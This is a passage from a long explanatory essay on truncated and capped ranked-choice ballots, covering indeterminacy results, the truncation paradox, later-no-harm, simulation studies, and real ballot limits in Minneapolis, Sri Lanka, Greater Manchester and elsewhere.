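The last ballot leaves out B, although the voter prefers B to C. It is therefore not the top part of the voter's ranking, which breaks the fixed-preference assumption even though the voter has no tactical motive. The voter's favourite still always comes first, and the researchers prove that only rules based entirely on first choices, such as plurality, are unaffected by the order in which candidates are presented. They have online voting in mind. The evidence they cite for the effect comes from people assessing candidates one after another, whereas a voter with a paper ballot can always go back up the list.

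### One set of preferences, many results

If voters can stop where they like, the result depends on where they stop as well as on what they prefer. In *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) call a voting system completely indeterminate if some set of voters, with fixed and honest rankings, could produce every possible order of finish. They proved that, with three or more candidates, this is true of any points system that gives voters more than one way to have the same ranking counted. Accepting short ballots gives voters that choice under every scoring rule except plurality. Under the Borda count with zero for unranked candidates, for example, a voter who prefers X to Y and Y to Z can give them 2, 1 and 0 points or 2, 0 and 0.

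They illustrate the problem with fifteen voters, of whom six rank ACB, five BCA and four CBA. Their calculation is for approval voting, in which voters vote for as many candidates as they like, but the example also works under the Borda count. A gets 12 points however many candidates each voter ranks. B gets 10 points plus one for each CBA voter who ranks a second candidate, and C gets 8 plus one for each of the other eleven voters who does.

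| CBA voters who rank B second | Others who rank C second | A | B | C | Order of finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 8 | A, B, C |
| 0 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 11 | A, C, B |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 8 | B, A, C |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 13 | B, C, A |
| 0 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 19 | C, A, B |
| 4 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 19 | C, B, A |

All six orders are possible. They are also all possible if unranked candidates get the average of the missing points, but different combinations of short ballots produce them.

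The general proof starts from an electorate in which every ranking has equally many supporters. If all voters rank the same number of candidates, all the candidates tie. Saari and Van Newenhizen show that small changes in how many candidates some voters rank can then produce any order of finish. They prove that this can also happen when there is a Condorcet winner, and even when the one-to-one majorities put all the candidates in a consistent order. The examples still hold after small changes in the voters' preferences, so they don't depend on an exact balance.

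The theorem covers possible outcomes, which may be far from the usual ones. For A to win outright in the fifteen-voter election, at least eight of the eleven voters who could help C must leave C out, and at least three of the four CBA voters must leave B out. If each voter instead had an independent 35% chance of stopping after one name, roughly the typical rate in American three-candidate races, C would still win outright about 86% of the time. Short ballots are a greater threat to C when concentrated among particular voters.

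In an instant runoff, the same fifteen voters can elect only A or B, so the result is steadier than under Borda. C, the Condorcet winner, has the fewest first choices and always goes out first, however many places the voters fill. A then wins if none of C's four supporters ranked B, and B wins if at least two did.

Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988) replied in *The responsiveness of approval voting* that indeterminacy is a virtue. They argued that voters who can decide how many candidates to support can show how strongly they feel and have no incentive to misrepresent their preferences. They also used data from a recent election to argue that the Borda count, which Saari and Van Newenhizen favoured, is highly vulnerable to strategic voters. Saari and Van Newenhizen answered in *Is approval voting an ‘unmitigated evil’?* (1988) that most profiles are indeterminate under approval voting, and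 that small groups of voters could decide the result.

That exchange was about approval voting, and the defence works less well for shortened rankings. A voter who approves a second candidate is deliberately expressing an opinion of that candidate. A voter who leaves second place empty on a ranked ballot may dislike the other candidates, but may also have got bored or never have heard of them, and the count treats all these ballots the same. The criticism also has a weakness, because it assumes that every voter could stop anywhere. Real voters with similar opinions probably stop in similar places, which would rule out many of the combinations that the theorem allows.

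### Ranking fewer candidates to get a better result

Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by leaving candidates off their ballots, which theorists call the truncation paradox. Steven Brams argued in 1982 that the American Mathematical Society's nomination procedure was vulnerable to this tactic. Fishburn and Brams (1984), in *Manipulability of voting by sincere truncation of preferences*, call it sincere truncation because voters still list the remaining candidates in their true order of preference.

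The hundred-voter election shows how it works. On full rankings, C wins the Borda count with 254 points, ahead of D with 242 and B with 230. B's 24 supporters rank BCDEA, so they give C 72 of those points. Suppose they name only B and everyone else still submits a full ranking:

| Points for candidates they leave out | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 108 | 230 | 182 | 194 | 142 | B |
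| Average | 144 | 230 | 218 | 230 | 178 | B and D tie |
| Optimistic (points for the next free place) | 180 | 230 | 254 | 266 | 214 | D |

If unranked candidates get zero points, the tactic elects their favourite. Nine of the 24 would be enough, because each takes three points from C and two from D, leaving C with 227 and D with 224.

C's 22 supporters can do the same. If both camps name only their favourite, B loses 66 points and C wins again by 182 to 164. If every voter did it, the election would become a single-vote contest and A would win. The tactic therefore works only while most other voters keep ranking.

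Under the optimistic treatment, shortening the ballot backfires. C keeps all its points, D gains 24, and B's supporters end up with their third choice instead of their second. *Scoring Rules, Ballot Truncation, and the Truncation Paradox* shows that scoring rules with a single count are immune to the paradox under this treatment, but vulnerable when unranked candidates get zero or the average. The probability of a paradox also generally depends on the treatment.

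To see the immunity for Borda points, suppose W is winning and some voters prefer V to W. On their full ballots, V leads W by one point for each place V is ranked above W. If those voters stop before reaching W, the optimistic treatment gives W the points for the first empty place, so V's lead can shrink or stay the same but can't grow. The same is true of every candidate they prefer to W, so stopping early can't get them a better winner. The modified Borda count gives the same result as the optimistic treatment, so it is also immune.

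Fishburn and Brams proved that no rule immune to sincere truncation can always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. If B's supporters name only B, for example, C's 59 to 41 win over D becomes a 35 to 41 loss, so C is no longer the Condorcet winner on the ballots. Under Copeland's rule, B and D then tie for first place with three wins each, giving B a chance of winning that full ballots didn't.

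Plurality is immune to truncation because voters can't name fewer than one candidate without abstaining. But Fishburn and Brams point out that a voter can still manipulate plurality by voting for someone other than their favourite. *Susceptibility to Manipulation by Sincere Truncation* describes truncation as a weak form of abstention, which explains why compulsory voting doesn't prevent truncation.

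### Later choices in an instant runoff

If B's supporters try the same tactic in an instant runoff, C still wins by 62 to 38. B stays in the count until the end, so the second choices on their 24 ballots are never used.

In an instant runoff, adding a lower choice to a ballot can't hurt any candidate ranked above it, because the lower choice counts only after all the higher ones have been eliminated. Douglas Woodall, who first described this property, called it later-no-harm. For the same reason, adding a lower choice can't help the candidates ranked above it either. The Borda count fails later-no-harm because, as in the example above, every point B's supporters give C counts against B.

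It might seem to follow that a voter in an instant runoff can never gain by stopping early. But the property protects only the candidates whom the voter has ranked. A lower choice can still affect the contest among the others, as with these 25 voters:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | P | Q | R | S |
| 6 | Q | R | P | S |
| 7 | R | S | Q | P |
| 9 | S | R | Q | P |

P is eliminated first, and P's three ballots pass to Q. Q and S then have 9 votes each and R has 7, so R is eliminated next. All seven of R's ballots pass to S, the candidate P's supporters like least, and S beats Q by 16 to 9.

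If those three voters had named only P, their ballots would not have transferred to Q. Q would have had 6 votes and been eliminated instead of R. Q's ballots would then have passed to R, who would have beaten S by 13 to 9. By ranking only P, these voters would have elected their third choice instead of their last. Their second-choice votes kept Q in the race, so R, the only remaining candidate who could beat S, was eliminated.

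To use this tactic, the three voters would need to know the order of elimination and where the votes of two other camps would go. The Borda tactic is much simpler, since B's supporters only need to know that C is B's main rival. This is a good reason to expect less tactical truncation in instant runoffs, although many voters still cast short ballots in them.

Candidates sometimes ask voters for short ballots. In Alaska's 2022 special election, Sarah Palin encouraged her supporters to rank only her, and 36% did. That is close to the usual rate for a three-candidate race, so her appeal may have had little effect, although only about 21% of Nick Begich's voters ranked him alone. *Candidate Moderation* calculates that if about 8,500 more of Palin's supporters had ranked only her, Mary Peltola would have replaced Begich as the Condorcet winner on the ballots, which would not have helped Palin.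 But under a rule that elects Condorcet winners, Peltola and Palin would both have had a reason to ask their supporters to rank no one else, because Begich beat each of them head to head when voters ranked everyone.

### Keeping a place for a serious contender

A cap on the number of places gives voters a different reason to change their ballots. A voter whose three favourites have no realistic chance, like the one in Minneapolis, may replace the second or third with a stronger candidate and still rank their first choice first.

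A few voters can undo the effect of a cap by changing their ballots. In the hundred-voter election with top-three ballots, A's 27 supporters write ADE, their ballots run out, and B beats C by 38 to 35. If four of them wrote ADC instead, C, who wins on full rankings, would beat B by 39 to 38. The change would not hurt those four voters, because D and E are both eliminated before A. Under the Borda count with zero for unranked candidates, two such voters would be enough.

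A's supporters might not do this, because A leads on first choices and supporters of the leader have the least obvious need for a fallback. They would see the danger only if they realized that A can't pick up votes from anyone else.

The closest experimental evidence comes from school choice, where families rank schools and many cities limit the length of the list. Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn (2010), in *Constrained School Choice*, had participants rank schools from a set of seven and paid them according to the school they got. Some could list all seven schools and others only three. Many more participants misreported their preferences when the list was short. Most of the misreporting came from including a safe school, where the participant had a good chance of a place. The limit also made the allocation less efficient and less stable.

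Voters with too few places on the ballot must also weigh their favourites against a safer option. But they have much less reason to plan carefully, because one ballot hardly ever decides an election, whereas a family that leaves out its safe school may bear the consequences itself. Voters also need polls to tell them who the safe options are, while the participants in the experiment knew where they had priority. On the other hand, parties and campaigns can tell voters how to fill in the ballot. The experiment makes it likely that some voters hedge when places are scarce, but we can't estimate how many from its figures.

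### Deserting a favourite under a single vote

A voter who can name only one candidate must give up their favourite to support a safer choice. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1985), in *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting*, note that candidates have to spend campaign time discouraging this. In the 1984 Democratic presidential primaries, for example, Jesse Jackson urged supporters to vote for him instead of voting tactically for Walter Mondale.

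In the hundred-voter election, single votes elect A with 27 to B's 24 and C's 22. Four of D's or E's supporters could prevent that by voting for B. If all 27 of D's and E's supporters switched to whichever of B and C they preferred, B would have 38 votes, C 35 and A 27. The instant runoff reaches the same totals in its third round by transferring votes, so voters don't have to guess whether to switch.

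This helps B more than it helps C. Once polls show that the contest is between A and B, C's supporters have a reason to switch to B too, since they all rank B second and A last. B would then beat A by 73 to 27, and C would get no votes despite beating every other candidate one to one. Tactical voting can therefore keep out the Condorcet loser without electing the full-ranking winner. A simulation that cuts ballots to sincere first choices would overstate A's chances here, but it would correctly predict that C loses under the single vote.

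Forsythe, Myerson, Rietz and Weber tested a similar situation in the laboratory in 1993. A majority of voters were split between two similar candidates, and a minority larger than either of those groups favoured a third. Sincere single votes would have elected the third candidate, the Condorcet loser. Polls before the vote significantly reduced how often that candidate won, and groups that voted together repeatedly learned to coordinate.

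The participants knew how many voters held each set of preferences and were paid according to who won. Voters in a public election have neither that information nor that payment, and in a field of five they may not know which candidate to unite behind. The experiment still shows that polls can change the winner of a single-vote election even when nobody's preferences change. When that happens, the votes don't accurately reflect first choices, and anyone who treats them as sincere will underestimate the support for minor candidates.

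### Simulating voters who stop early or make mistakes

Simulations can't easily include all these reactions, but recent ones do allow for short and mistaken ballots. One approach gives each generated ballot a random length. *Simulating Single Transferable Voting for the Colorado House of Representatives* describes how Hoffman and colleagues drew these lengths from real Cambridge ballots. This method reproduces how often voters stop early, but it assumes that a voter's opinions don't affect how many candidates they rank.

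*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* compares this with truncation that depends on voters' opinions. The researchers used survey answers to place 100,001 voters per state on a line from −0.5 to 0.5, chose three or four of them at random as candidates, and repeated this 100,000 times. In the version based on opinions, voters in a four-candidate race left out any candidate more than 0.26 away from them. In other versions, voters abstained if no candidate was close, or misjudged each candidate's position by up to 0.14.

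The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter with four candidates and an electorate in two camps, averaged over all states:

| Voters' behaviour | Instant runoff | Condorcet method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks all four accurately | 0.142 | 0.101 | 40.6% |
| Voters leave out distant candidates | 0.148 | 0.144 | 2.8% |
| Same, with abstention and misjudgement | 0.183 | 0.173 | 5.8% |

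With full rankings, the Condorcet method elects much more central candidates than instant runoff does. Short ballots remove nearly all of that advantage, because Condorcet winners move outward while instant-runoff winners hardly change position. Condorcet winners probably move outward because a far-left voter who names only the left-wing candidate no longer helps the centrist against the right-wing one, and the same happens on the far right.

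In one set of Michigan simulations, the two methods chose different winners in about 35% of elections, even though the winners' average distances were similar.

Misjudgement made the least difference. It altered about 55% of ballots in four-candidate races but, on its own, barely changed the results in most states. Each voter's mistakes were random, so in a large electorate they mostly cancelled out. The effects of leaving out distant candidates don't cancel out, because voters with similar opinions leave out the same candidates. Real mistakes may affect results more than simulated ones, since a misleading campaign can push many voters in the same direction.

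Real voters may not stop ranking candidates at a fixed distance. The researchers concede that someone close to one candidate and far from two others might still rank all three, to place their least favorite last. They also note that voters might rank more or fewer candidates if the counting rule changed.

McCune and Wilson used random truncation in their three-candidate simulations, giving every voter a 35% chance of naming only one candidate. They measured how often instant runoff elected the candidate with the greatest total distance from the voters:

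| Electorate | Full rankings | 35% name only one |
|---|---|---|
| One central group | 0.19% | 1.4% |
| Two equal camps | 0.69% | 9.8% |
| Two camps, split 60 to 40 | 3.68% | 3.7% |
| Equal camps on each of two issues | 2.70% | 21.2% |

Random truncation removes about a third of the votes that would otherwise transfer. This makes the leader on first choices harder to overtake, so the count behaves more like plurality, which elects this kind of candidate more often. The effect is large in an evenly polarized electorate, even though the voters' opinions don't change.

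The same truncation seems to improve the results when they are measured by Borda score, but a candidate's distance from the voters is the better guide to how short ballots affect the choice of winner. In the electorate with equal camps on two issues, instant runoff elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 12.08% of elections with full rankings, but in only 0.3% with short ballots and averaged points. Borda scores are calculated from the ballots, so shortening the ballots changes the scores as well as the winner, while a candidate's distance from the voters stays the same however many candidates they rank.

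## Why short ballots are common

In most elections, from parliaments to club committees, each voter names one candidate, and several places that have adopted ranking let voters rank only three. The usual reasons for short ballots are practical. Some of them favour a single vote over any kind of ranking, but give little reason to limit a ranking to three candidates rather than six or ten.

### The effort of ranking

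A voter who compares candidates two at a time needs 11 comparisons to find a favourite among twelve and at least 29 to rank all twelve. Much of the extra work goes into ranking candidates the voter doesn't expect to support.

*The Politics, Promise and Peril of Ranked Choice Voting* (Tolbert, 2021) brings together several studies of how voters cope with ranked ballots. In one, Joseph Coll analysed a November 2019 survey of 1,000 likely Democratic primary voters. Respondents ranked Biden, Buttigieg, Harris, Sanders and Warren by dragging the names into numbered boxes on a screen, then rated how hard this was. About 41% found it very easy and 27% somewhat easy, while 13% found it somewhat hard and 6.5% very hard.

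Only 117 of the 1,000 respondents left any candidate off. After allowing for age, income and other traits, Coll estimated the chance of an incomplete ranking at 8% for people who found the task very easy and nearly 34% for those who found it very hard. The causation could run in either direction, because someone with no opinion of two candidates might both leave them off and call the task hard. Difficulty also can't explain every short ballot, since older respondents found ranking harder than younger ones but were less likely to leave candidates off.

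Ranking five nationally known candidates is an easy test for likely primary voters. In Santa Fe, New Mexico's five-candidate election in 2018, 87.6% of voters ranked at least two candidates, but only 65.5% ranked all five.

Voters in local elections often know little about the minor candidates. Coll reports that in the three-place elections studied by Burnett and Kogan, between 27% and 48% of ballots named fewer than three different candidates. Burnett and Kogan attributed this at least partly to voters not knowing enough to rank more than a few. Alvarez, Hall and Levin, whom Coll cites, found nearly the same rate of incomplete ballots with and without party labels. This suggests that lack of knowledge is not the whole explanation, because a label tells voters something about an unfamiliar candidate, and removing it should make short ballots more common.

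### Marking errors

More places on a ballot give voters more chances to make a mistake. For another study in the same collection, Maloy and Ward had more than 6,000 people in four American states vote online in a mock presidential election just before the March 2020 primaries. They randomly assigned each person to tick one name, rank the candidates or grade them, on a ballot that listed either six or eight candidates, also at random. The software let people break the instructions much as they could on paper.

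Maloy and Ward distinguished mismarked ballots, which break at least one instruction, from void ballots, which can't count for anyone. A ballot that ranks one candidate first and two others second is mismarked, but its first choice still counts. A ballot that ranks two candidates first is void.

With eight candidates, ranking raised the chance of a mismarked ballot by about 11 percentage points compared with ticking one name. Ranking didn't significantly raise the chance of a void ballot with either list of candidates. Most of the extra mistakes therefore invalidated only part of a voter's ranking.

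The ranking ballot had only six places, even for people who saw eight candidates. Maloy and Ward think some of these people probably broke the rules by giving sixth place to several candidates they disliked. If so, the limit on ranks caused some of the errors that people often expect a limit to prevent.

It is unclear from real elections whether ranking leads to more rejected ballots. Maloy and Ward report that the share of rejected ballots in Scottish council elections rose from 0.8% to 1.8% when Scotland introduced ranking in 2007, but Scotland also switched from single-seat to multi-seat wards that year. In San Francisco, the combined share of blank and invalid votes fell slightly in the first ranked elections.

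### Paper and machines

On a ballot designed for a scanner, each candidate usually has a row and each rank a column. With 15 candidates, a three-place ballot needs 45 ovals and a full ranking needs 225. Portland, Maine, has used a full-ranking grid, which Tomlinson and colleagues reproduce beside Minneapolis's much simpler one. Australian and Irish voters instead write numbers next to the names, so their ballots need only one box per candidate, however many candidates a voter ranks.

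For *Reform Meets Reality*, written for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, Kincannon, Menon and Thorning (2025) interviewed or surveyed American election officials in places with and without ranked voting. Multnomah County, Oregon, which contains most of Portland, spent $313,950 on extra ballot paper in 2024, when its ranked ballot had 30 candidates. Maine's ranked elections in 2018 cost $440,000, including $268,000 to print one more ballot page.

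These figures measure the cost of ranking compared with a single vote, not the savings from limiting the number of ranks, and Portland already stopped at six. One-time costs also varied widely. A 2022 survey that Kincannon and colleagues cite put the average at $155,000, but only about $40,000 without the highest and lowest answers.

Sherrie Swensen, the clerk of Salt Lake County, Utah, asked for a limit on the number of ranks after running ranked elections in 2021. Utah's ballot had as many ranks as candidates, which Swensen thought was confusing for voters. In remarks that Tomlinson and colleagues quote, the clerk recommended three or five ranks and gave Minneapolis and St. Paul as examples. Swensen's advice deserves weight because the clerk had run such elections, but the experiment by Maloy and Ward gives some reason to doubt that a limit makes ranking less confusing.

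San Francisco used to let voters rank only three candidates because its first machines for ranked ballots could read only three choices. The city's charter, which voters amended in 2002 to introduce ranking, lets people rank every candidate unless the equipment can't handle it, in which case the elections director may set a limit of no fewer than three. A defeated candidate challenged the three-choice limit, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2011. The city raised the limit to ten in 2019, when it got new machines.

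Limits can also last because they are written into law. The *Ballot* section of the Berkeley Municipal Code sets the limit at three rankings and allows the city council to raise it by resolution. Until the council does so, the limit stays at three even if better voting machines become available.

Other parts of election administration are just as slow to change. Minneapolis at first had no software for counting ranked ballots, so its staff built a method using spreadsheets. The staff were still using it nearly 15 years later, according to Kincannon and colleagues, because legislators hadn't passed the laws needed to replace it.

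### Counting the votes and explaining the result

Single votes are easy to count in many places at once. Each polling place reports one total per candidate, and the election office adds up the totals. An instant runoff is harder to count this way, because nobody knows whom to eliminate until every first choice has been counted. With 16 candidates, a polling place would have to report 3,616 totals to cover every way of ranking one, two or three of them.

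In practice, officials bring the ballots or their electronic records together. Minneapolis took 15 days to count its first ranked election in 2009, when staff sorted ballots by hand. City of Minneapolis' *RCV process changes and results* reports that the count took three days in 2013, after the city bought new machines, and one day in 2017, after it enlarged the counting team and began eliminating more candidates at once. Voters could rank three candidates in all three elections, so the improvement came from equipment, staff and procedure. Once the records are electronic, software can run the count in seconds, and a few extra ranks should add little delay.

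A single-vote result is also easier to explain, since one column of numbers shows who won and by how much. Officials in Minneapolis and Arlington, Virginia, initially publish only first choices, because partial reports of transferred votes can confuse the public and the media. Mistakes do more damage when a voting method is new. In New York's 2021 mayoral primary, officials accidentally included 135,000 test ballots in the results, and Kincannon and colleagues say the error reduced trust in ranked voting.

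Single votes are easier to count and explain than rankings, but limiting voters to three ranks doesn't make a ranked count simpler. The count still proceeds in rounds, and officials have more exhausted ballots to explain.

### Two-place and three-place ballots in use

Voting methods can count ballots of similar length quite differently. The last column shows the result each method would give for the hundred-voter electorate, in which C wins on full rankings.

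| Election | Names on a ballot | Count | Result for the hundred voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis mayor | 1 to 3 | Instant runoff | B beats C, 38 to 35 |
| Papua New Guinea's parliament | Exactly 3 | Instant runoff in each seat | B beats C, 38 to 35 |
| Sri Lanka's president | 1 to 3 | Only the top two stay in after the first count | B beats A, 73 to 27 |
| Greater Manchester mayor | 1 or 2 | Only the top two stay in after the first count | B beats A, 60 to 27 |
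| Heisman Trophy | 3 | 3, 2 and 1 points | B 157, C 154, D 142 |

B wins in all five cases, but not always because the ballot is short. In Sri Lanka and Greater Manchester, C would be third on first choices and be eliminated immediately, so B would win even with full rankings. In the other three, C would win if the ballot and the count included every rank.

Minneapolis elected its mayor in November 2025 from 16 candidates. The City of Minneapolis's *2025 Minneapolis Municipal Election Results* (2025) lists 61,444 first choices for Jacob Frey and 46,614 for Omar Fateh. After transfers, Frey won by 73,723 to 65,377, and 8,256 ballots (5.6%) were exhausted.

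The three-rank limit can't have changed that winner if voters' preferences were otherwise the same. All the other candidates together had 39,298 first choices, fewer than Fateh alone, so Frey and Fateh would have reached the final round on ballots of any length. Even if every exhausted ballot had gone to Fateh, Frey would still have won by 90 votes.

Papua New Guinea has used its three-name ballot in general elections since 2007. Under the previous single-vote system, dozens of candidates might compete for one seat, and many winners had less than a fifth of the vote. Voters must now name three candidates for their ballot to count. They write names or candidate numbers in three spaces, which keeps the ballot compact even in a large field. But with around 30 candidates in a typical seat, many voters can have all three of their choices eliminated before the final count.

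Sri Lankan voters may mark up to three preferences for president. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate everyone except the top two. Each ballot for an eliminated candidate then passes to its second choice if that is one of the finalists, and otherwise to its third. The country first needed this second count in September 2024, when 38 candidates stood. Anura Kumara Dissanayake led Sajith Premadasa by 5,634,915 votes to 4,363,035 in the first count and won by 5,740,179 to 4,530,902 after the second.

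In the Sri Lankan election, about 3.3 million people voted for candidates other than the two finalists, and only some 273,000 of their ballots, or 8%, transferred to either finalist. In Minneapolis, 79% did. Both ballots have three places, so the number of places can't explain the difference. Most Sri Lankan voters seem to have treated the election as a single vote, as they could safely have done in every earlier one. To win, Premadasa would have needed about 70% of the ballots that didn't transfer to either finalist.

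The Heisman Trophy goes to the outstanding player in American college football each year. Its electors, mostly sports journalists and former winners, name three players, who receive 3, 2 and 1 points. This is the modified Borda count with three places, and in 2008 it changed the winner:

| Player | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bradford | 300 | 315 | 196 | 1,726 |
| Colt McCoy | 266 | 288 | 230 | 1,604 |
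| Tim Tebow | 309 | 207 | 234 | 1,575 |

Tebow received the most first-place votes and would have won on a single-vote ballot, but he finished third. Bradford's lead was large enough that the usual alternative scoring scales would probably not have changed the result. A three-name ballot also suits an award whose voters can't have studied every player in the country.

### The return of England's two-preference ballot

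English mayors were first elected under the supplementary vote, which let voters mark a first and a second choice. The Elections Act 2022 replaced it with a single vote. Dixon (2026), in *Commencing the provisions of the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act*, announced that a new law would restore the second choice, on the grounds that it gives the winner broader support.

By December 2026, the change had taken effect for only some of the offices it covers. Ministers brought in the rules for mayors of combined authorities early because Greater Manchester was about to need a new mayor. The rules for the other mayors and for police and crime commissioners were still not in force in November, when a minister promised separate legislation "in due course" in an answer published in UK Parliament's *Mayors* (2026).

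In Greater Manchester's mayoral election on 30 July, Labour's Bev Craig won 47.15% of first choices and Reform UK's Sian Astley won 21% (The Straits Times, *Labour’s Bev Craig elected mayor of Greater Manchester*, 2026). Second choices added more than 58,000 votes to Craig's total and 45,250 to Astley's, and Craig won by 309,525 to 157,178.

By these figures, roughly 60% of voters who backed an eliminated candidate gave their second choice to a finalist. About 66,000 ballots dropped out of the count, far fewer than Craig's lead. A single-vote ballot would also have elected Craig, but with less than half the vote. With second choices counted, Craig had the support of about 58% of everyone who cast a valid first choice.

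Under the supplementary vote, supporters of minor candidates have to predict which two candidates will lead, because their second choice counts only if it goes to one of those two. In an instant runoff with the same two-place ballot, a second choice for the third- or fourth-placed candidate would have a better chance of counting.

### Meetings, clubs and online polls

In a meeting, people can vote by raising a hand once. Collecting full rankings would take paper, time and someone to do the arithmetic, which is hard to justify for choosing a restaurant or a meeting date.

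A group meeting in one room can get much of the benefit of a ranking by voting more than once. If the hundred voters raise their hands only once, A wins. If they vote in rounds, dropping the last-placed candidate after each one, and everyone always votes for their favourite among those left, C wins, as in the instant runoff on full rankings. Nobody has to rank candidates who might never matter, and people can talk between rounds. But they can also see how others are voting, which makes tactical voting easier.

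Robert's Rules of Order, the standard American manual for meetings, recommends repeated ballots over a ranked one when members can vote again. Ranking is more useful for a postal vote or a large membership, since holding another round would be slow and some people might not return for it.

Online polls have no printing costs, and software can count any kind of ballot immediately, so the limits are the screen and the user's patience. Tapping one option takes a second, while ordering twelve on a phone means dragging names around a list that may not fit on the display. Many chat apps let users tick one or several options but not rank them, so the popularity of single-choice polls is weak evidence that people prefer them. Better evidence would come from tools that offer several kinds of ballot, especially if organizers had to choose one instead of accepting a default.

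Committees with more at stake sometimes lengthen their ballots. Baseball writers voting for the Cy Young Award, which goes to the best pitchers, named three players until 2009 and have named five since 2010. A few dozen people who follow the sport for a living can reasonably rank more candidates than the general public can.

### The case for more places

Supporters of longer ballots mainly want fewer ballots to run out of ranked candidates. Jeanne Massey of FairVote Minnesota, which campaigned for ranked voting in Minneapolis, told the Star Tribune that the limit of three rankings was "an artificial cap" that increased the number of exhausted ballots. Longer ballots help more when more candidates run. Three rankings are enough for four candidates, but cover fewer than a fifth of a field of 16.

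A longer ballot also doesn't require voters to fill every place. The Minnesota Star Tribune (2025) found that about 18% of voters in the 2025 Minneapolis election ranked only Frey. These voters made up more than 40% of Frey's first-choice supporters, and they could have done the same on a longer ballot. A cap restricts only voters who want to rank more candidates, and it can push them to use their last place tactically.

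A large grid affects everyone, including people who want to mark only one name. They have to find the right oval among more columns, and the county has to print them all. This seems a good argument against fifteen columns but a weak one against five or six. Neighbouring St. Paul allows six ranks (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *How ranked-choice voting works*, 2025), and Maine lets voters rank everyone.

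Defenders of a cap can also cite the tests on real elections, in which a three-rank limit changed only about 3% of winners. However, those tests left out the crowded races held under such a limit. A city that often has ten or more candidates has a stronger reason to pay for extra columns than a town that usually has four.

Australia goes furthest in requiring long ballots. Voters for its House of Representatives must number every candidate, and a ballot that stops well short of that is invalid. Every valid ballot therefore still counts in the final round. But voters lose their whole vote for a mistake that would, at most, void a lower choice on an American ballot. About 5% of ballots in recent House elections have been invalid, although some voters left theirs blank on purpose.

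Australian parties hand out cards with a suggested ranking, so voters don't have to work out the whole order alone. Tolbert cites research by Benjamin Reilly showing that such endorsements influence how people rank. A full ranking may therefore partly reflect the party's view of the minor candidates instead of the voter's own.

Australia has also tried less demanding rules. New South Wales lets voters stop after their first choice in elections to its lower house, and Queensland did the same from 1992 until its parliament restored compulsory full ranking in 2016. Australia began accepting partial rankings in federal Senate elections that same year.
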